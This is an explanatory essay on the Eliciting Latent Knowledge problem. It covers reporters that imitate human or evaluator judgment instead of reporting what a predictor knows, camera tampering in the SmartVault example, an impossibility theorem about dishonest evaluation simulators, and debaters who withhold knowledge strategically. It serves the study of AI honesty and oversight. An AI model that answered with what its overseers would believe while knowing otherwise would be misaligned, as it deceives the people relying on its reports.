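The least ambitious one comes from the builder-breaker game. A trusted person operates the vault and writes the labels. The breaker replied with a reporter that checks for every weakness people could think of.

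Even this reporter can't work out everything an operator might do, because an operator could encrypt a message that would take a watcher exponentially long to read, but it doesn't need to. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it must have recognised the weakness that the operator used, so a reporter that makes its best effort should find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. In both cases, the labels don't favour the direct translator over this reporter.

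The two reporters disagree only about attacks beyond human understanding, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about. An operator might find such an attack by chance, but it would surprise the operator as much as the watcher, and the label would be wrong.

### Labels from people whom AI has taught

People could instead learn about the transistors through methods such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. All three break a hard task into smaller parts until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods produce assistants that do research and report the results as honestly as they can. The operator can then use what the assistants discover, and a reporter limited to what people understood before gets those scenes wrong.

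The counterexample is about efficiency. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors, whether or not anyone can explain the adjustments. People change their view of the world through arguments and experiments that they can follow. There's no particular reason for the two processes to acquire the same knowledge equally efficiently. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a second model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

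ARC wants a solution that adds little to the cost of an AI, because developers might leave out an expensive one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor costs 100 units to train, the safeguard can cost at most 10, and explaining everything the predictor knows would cost 1,000. The assistants explain what they can for 10 units, and people use those explanations to label scenes. A reporter that reasons as well as possible from the same explanations gets every label right, but misses any tampering that people could recognize only with the knowledge left unexplained. More honest debaters wouldn't help, because the judge can learn only what somebody can explain within the budget.

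A builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing research can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would be a valid reply, but don't see how to show it. So gradient descent may learn things that such research would miss, but the argument doesn't establish that it will.

### People adopting the best available model

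If gradient descent finds better models of the world than research does, perhaps people could adopt its results. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. It considers possible changes to a person's model of the world, trains an AI to forecast what predictions the person would make after each change, and searches for the change that gives the best predictions. A penalty discourages changes that people find implausible. Roughly, the search looks for the change *c* with the highest value of

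log *p*(data | a person who has adopted *c*) + log *p*(*c*, in that person's judgment)

A special kind of debate could do something similar, where the debaters propose whole models and the judge tests them against the data. Each move would be about as long as the list of numbers that makes up the debater's own network.

If the method works as intended, it removes the gap between research and gradient descent, so the operator can use the best model that can be found with the available computing power. But that model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. It could also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted the model could predict the video extremely well and still be unable to label whether the diamond is in the room. This is the same ontology mismatch that made the complexity penalty fail.

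Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to how many of their neighbours are alive. They imagine people who live in this world and see only the number of live cells in each large block. These people explain what they see with a short list of objects, including a "D", which contains five live cells and moves diagonally. The predictor models complete histories of individual cells and has no variable for a D, so the direct translator can report one only by searching for the exact pattern of cells that makes it up.

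The information needed to write that pattern down grows in proportion to its number of cells, but the rules people use for the object's behaviour needn't grow as fast. For large enough objects, a reporter that applies those rules can therefore be simpler than one that translates, even though the predictor follows only the three rules of the game.

A mismatch in physics, where people think about solid bodies and an AI thinks about atoms, is a clear example, but the researchers don't think it very likely. An AI might also use higher-level concepts, predicting events from principles of sociology without considering any individual's beliefs. The researchers worry most about messier cases, in which an AI's way of thinking doesn't match anything people would recognise as a concept. They write that people can recognise some of the internal computations in large language models, but that many others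 are unrecognisable.

A mismatch doesn't always make the right answer unclear. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably answer that there was miasma, because people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If somebody poisoned the guests, it should answer that there wasn't. (The researchers wouldn't use this case against a proposal, because "miasma" is too vague for an answer to be clearly wrong.)

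They don't think the mismatch makes ELK hopeless either. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code. Discovering the universe's rules through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to people and tables. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But to train a reporter this way, researchers would have to specify how to recognise the right match for any model, and nobody knows how to do that. Without such a test, the search for a reporter can still produce a human simulator, though one that imitates people with the best understanding they could reach.

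### Could the simulator be too expensive?

Simulating these well-taught people would be a large task. The Alignment Research Center considers the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. If imitating people at that limit were slower or more complex than translating, training might produce the direct translator instead. The process might also lead people to the right answer every time, in which case imitating them would do no harm.

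The Center accepts that both are possible, but before relying on either it wants a new argument that the extra complexity matters for predicting the training labels. This is fair, because a reporter can label a scene in which a robber walks out with the diamond without reproducing a thousand years of assisted research. If shortcuts are enough to label every scene in training, then training never penalizes the simulator for the full complexity of that research.

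Some contest entrants hoped that a reporter trained on the judgments of better and better evaluators would extrapolate to the truth. Suppose the labels come from evaluators 1 to 10, each with more time and help than the last. The reporter may learn to imitate a hypothetical evaluator 12, who is better than all of them but still misses some tampering. Trainers could attach the evaluator's number to each label and later ask for evaluator 1,000's judgment. But no such evaluator exists, and a model that has learned how the labels are produced might treat the number as a mistake.

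### Help from weaker systems

Debate may not have to work for every future AI. Christiano and colleagues describe a hope, common among people who are optimistic about alignment in practice, that debate and similar methods will be good enough for weaker AIs. Developers would train only these weaker AIs, perhaps using interpretability to reduce the risk of deception, and use them to help solve the problem for stronger ones.

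The four premises don't refute this hope, because a weaker predictor may know little that people can't learn from it. But the hope depends on timing, since the assistants have to become useful for alignment research before they rely on important knowledge they can't explain. Christiano and colleagues worry that methods requiring people to keep up with AI could fail soon after AI reaches human level, leaving little time to find new ones. They don't claim to know that this will happen, and they would push debate and amplification as far as they could if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice.

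Several prize-winning entries tried more directly to keep reporters honest as predictors become more powerful. They train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the complexity of the changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about it. For each later predictor, updating the translator slightly might always be easier than switching to human simulation.

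The breaker responds with a predictor that develops a second method of prediction. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking cells and later begin to track moving objects, giving the new method only a little weight at first. The translator must then learn to translate a part of the predictor that hardly affects the forecast yet. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler, which would leave a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and gives the answers a person would give about the rest.

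### When several reporters agree

Another proposed safeguard is to train several reporters and keep those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center rejected contest entries that did this. Agreement can help only if some of the reporters are direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with each other, and selecting for agreement will favour them.

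Suppose each of five reporters has a 30% chance of being a human simulator. If the chances are independent, all five are simulators about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If a single fault in the training method makes either all of them simulators or none, all five are simulators 30% of the time. In both cases the five simulators all report that the diamond is safe, so their agreement looks the same whether it comes from a rare coincidence or a shared fault.

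Christiano and colleagues recommend looking for disagreement instead. They would train reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any one of them reports tampering. If four reporters are human simulators and one is a direct translator, a majority vote would accept a plan that tampers with the screen to make it look flawless, while this rule would reject it. They argue that a reporter with an alarming answer that no person would have given is more likely to be right than the majority. The argument fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming, or for being different for its own sake. The rule also fails if all five reporters are simulators, because none of them would report the tampering.

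### An impossibility theorem

ARC's counterexamples are stories about particular predictors. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues published a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their proof uses causal influence diagrams, in which nodes are variables and arrows are causal influences. The variables include facts about the world, a model's decisions and the rewards it trains on. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the model has the variable's value when it decides.

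In the main example, an AI reads a weather report with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. A variable is observable at a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent if it doesn't. No instrument measures sunshine, so sunshine is latent, although the AI may be able to infer it from the other measurements. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for the people who ask the questions, because the reward can't depend directly on anything they don't observe.

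Something can be "latent" in this sense without anybody hiding it. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, and the objects that caused them are then latent for both. The drone may still know far more about those objects, because the operator can't interpret the measurements.

Honesty depends on what the model believes. Let *o* be what the model observes and Pr_A the probabilities in its own model of the world. Its answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

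Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

The honest answer is the model's best guess, and the truthful answer is the actual value of *Y*. A referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call because he trusts it is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two answers are the same for models that are capable enough and have enough information.

A best guess can leave out a lot of useful information. In ARC's example of the suspicious memory accesses, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance, so the honest answer under this definition is that no tampering occurred. The diamond's owner would surely want to know that the chance was 49%. Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question could ask for probabilities instead, and that the definition would then have to change.

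The theorem also needs an evaluator, which forms its own best guess and gives the model a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a model that always answers with the evaluator's guess. It generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator doesn't have to be a person. There are two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that gets the best possible reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator.
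- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable models may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

The proof of the second result compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer that matches the evaluator. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same behaviour is best for both goals. A model that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation gets the highest possible reward throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this model knowingly gives the wrong answer.

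Much of the theorem's conclusion follows from how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". They call a strategy indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem therefore gives no probability that training will go wrong. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. But if someone showed that gradient descent reliably produces honest models, a strategy could use ordinary feedback without being indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem proves that perfect feedback isn't enough to guarantee honesty without some further reason to expect training to produce an honest model.

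The theorem doesn't depend on ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world itself and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so the problem arises even when translation is easy. Ontology mismatch adds a separate difficulty. When nothing in the model's picture corresponds to the question, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

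### Does it cover a judge who scores debates?

The diagrams in the theorem contain one model that gives one answer, and the answer doesn't affect what the evaluator believes, whereas a debater's statements are meant to change the evaluator's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues restrict several of their results to "unmediated" tasks, in which a decision can't influence the reward through other variables, and debate isn't such a task. The result about perfect feedback doesn't need this restriction, but it concerns a model rewarded for matching the evaluator, not for persuading it. So neither result, as stated, covers a debater.

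The theorem does apply if debate only supplies the labels. Suppose two models debate, a judge decides, and a third model is trained to give the judge's answer. The judge and the debate together are the evaluator. If their verdicts are right on every training question but would be wrong on some others, training may produce a model that predicts verdicts, which is equivalent to ARC's simulator of well-taught people.

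If people want to question the debaters themselves, the proof would have to cover several models and several decisions. It would probably still be unclear whether a debater was arguing for the truth or arguing to win, because both call for the same moves unless a dishonest argument can win, for example an obfuscated one whose flaw neither side can find.

Debate could still avoid the conclusion if it made the evaluator right in every situation. Taken literally, the theorem rules this out, because the situations it considers include changes to any variable, even the evaluator's own judgment, such as when someone bribes the evaluator. In practice, it matters much more whether the evaluator is wrong in cases like the flawless screen, which the theorem doesn't address.

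### Does reading activations escape it?

The theorem treats a model as a rule that assigns behaviour to every possible situation, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same model even if their activations differ. A strategy that inspected the activations, recognised evaluation simulators and rejected them wouldn't be indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. A penalty on the reporter's computation could fall outside the theorem for the same reason. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work.

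Giving a reporter the activations isn't enough. In a diagram, this adds an arrow from the activations to the reporter's decision. Friedl and colleagues describe a telescope the same way. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. But if only the reporter can read the activations, the evaluator's guesses are no better than before. ARC's reporter reads the predictor's activations from the start, yet the human simulator still fits its training data.

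A natural language autoencoder has no evaluator of this kind, because its reward depends on how well the reconstructor recovers the activations, which developers can observe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, but a similar ambiguity remains. In Denamganaï's example, a verbalizer that swaps "safe" and "gone" earns the same reward as an honest one if its reconstructor swaps them back. This ambiguity is worse because the reward can't separate the two verbalizers even though they disagree throughout training. Reading activations gets around the theorem only if it comes with a test of honesty, and that test can't just be people's opinion of the answers.

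### How much a second model can add

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, analyzes debate by calculating how much two models can achieve together. Young represents each possible output as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space of many dimensions. Each model can represent only the outputs in a flat part of that space, like a tabletop in a room. An output scores well if it points in a preferred direction *w*, a vector of length 1.

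*K* is the best score that the better of the two models can get alone. Geometrically, it is the length of the shadow that *w* casts on that model's part of the space. The other symbol, η, is the length of the piece of *w* that the second model's directions add, measured at right angles to everything the first model can represent. Young calls η the private information value. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best score with both models' directions is the square root of *K*² + η², so the gain from the second model is

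Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*

With *K* = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the gain is √0.65 − 0.8, or about 0.006. With η = 0.6, it is √1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so making η six times as large makes the gain about 32 times as large. Because *w* has length 1, *K*² + η² can't be more than 1, so 0.6 is the largest η any second model could have here. For small η, the gain is roughly η²/(2*K*), so a second model with only a little relevant knowledge of its own is hardly worth running.

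Two copies of the same model have η = 0 and gain nothing from debate. Young concludes that debate between copies is no better than having one model criticise its own answers against a set of written principles. In Young's framework, self-play therefore removes the advantage of having a second debater, although Irving and colleagues presented it as a convenient way to match the debaters' abilities. Young also connects the formula to a finding by Goel and colleagues (2025) that leading models' errors become more alike as the models improve, which would make a second model less useful as a check.

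### Does debate pool what both models know?

The formula assumes that debate can reach every combination of the two models' directions, including outputs that neither model could represent alone. All the gain comes from these combinations. If the judge picks the better of two finished answers, as in the basic form of debate, the best possible score is the better model's own *K*, so the gain is always zero.

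Combining can also be much harder than the formula suggests. Take two models that can each represent only a single direction, and let *K* = 0.8 and η = 0.6. As long as the directions differ at all, together they span a whole plane, so η stays at 0.6 however close they are. What changes is the amount of each that it takes to build *w*:

| Angle between the two models' directions | Gain in the formula | Amount of the first direction | Amount of the second direction |
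|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10° | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 1° | 0.2 | 35.2 | 34.4 |

In the last two rows, the second direction has to be subtracted from the first, and the remainder is small compared with either. At 1°, a 1% error in one model's contribution would move the result by about a third of its length. Two nearly identical models would therefore need almost perfect precision to get the gain the formula predicts.

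Young shows that the gain grows with the angle θ in the special case where *w* is equally close to both models' directions. Then η = *K* tan(θ/2), and the gain is about 0.4% of *K* at 10° and 41% at 90°. This fits the intuition that models help each other more when they differ more, but the general formula doesn't guarantee it.

Debaters also need a reason to contribute what they know. In one of Young's examples, each debater can share its knowledge or argue strategically for its own side. Both receive the score of the joint answer, and a debater that argues strategically also gets a bonus λ. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both share, 0.8 if both argue strategically and 0.5 if only one shares. With λ = 0.1, the first debater expects 1 from sharing and 0.9 from arguing strategically, so it shares, and the second does too. With λ = 0.3, the second debater would still share if the first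 did, but the first can get 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 by arguing strategically. Both therefore argue strategically, and the joint answer loses the 0.2 that sharing would have added.

In this example the debaters cooperate as long as λ is below 0.2, but only because they share the score of the joint answer. In ordinary debate, one side's gain is the other's loss. If each debater's reward is its own payoff minus its opponent's, the shared score cancels out and any positive bonus makes strategic argument the better choice, so pooling would fail at every λ above zero. This suggests that the pooled score is a poor guide to how strictly competitive debaters would behave.

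Young also models withholding over many rounds. If a debater has *m* relevant directions of its own and always reveals the most useful one next, the other debater has all of them after at most *m* rounds. If it reveals directions only a tenth as useful by Young's measure, the process may take about ten times as long. If it reveals only irrelevant directions, the other debater learns nothing relevant, however long they debate.

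A further assumption matters more for ELK. Young's judge scores every output perfectly, and both models' outputs fit into one shared space, which again leaves out ontology mismatch. Such a judge would give the answer "the diamond is safe" a low score whenever it was false, so nobody would need debate to find out. The formula measures only what a second model knows that the first doesn't, so it leaves out knowledge that both models have and the judge lacks.

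This explains why Young's result doesn't conflict with the experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which two copies of one model helped a judge answer questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Young describes η as the amount of latent knowledge debate can elicit. But two copies of the SmartVault's predictor that both represent the theft have η = 0, even though the owner would learn what the camera doesn't show from one true sentence by either copy.
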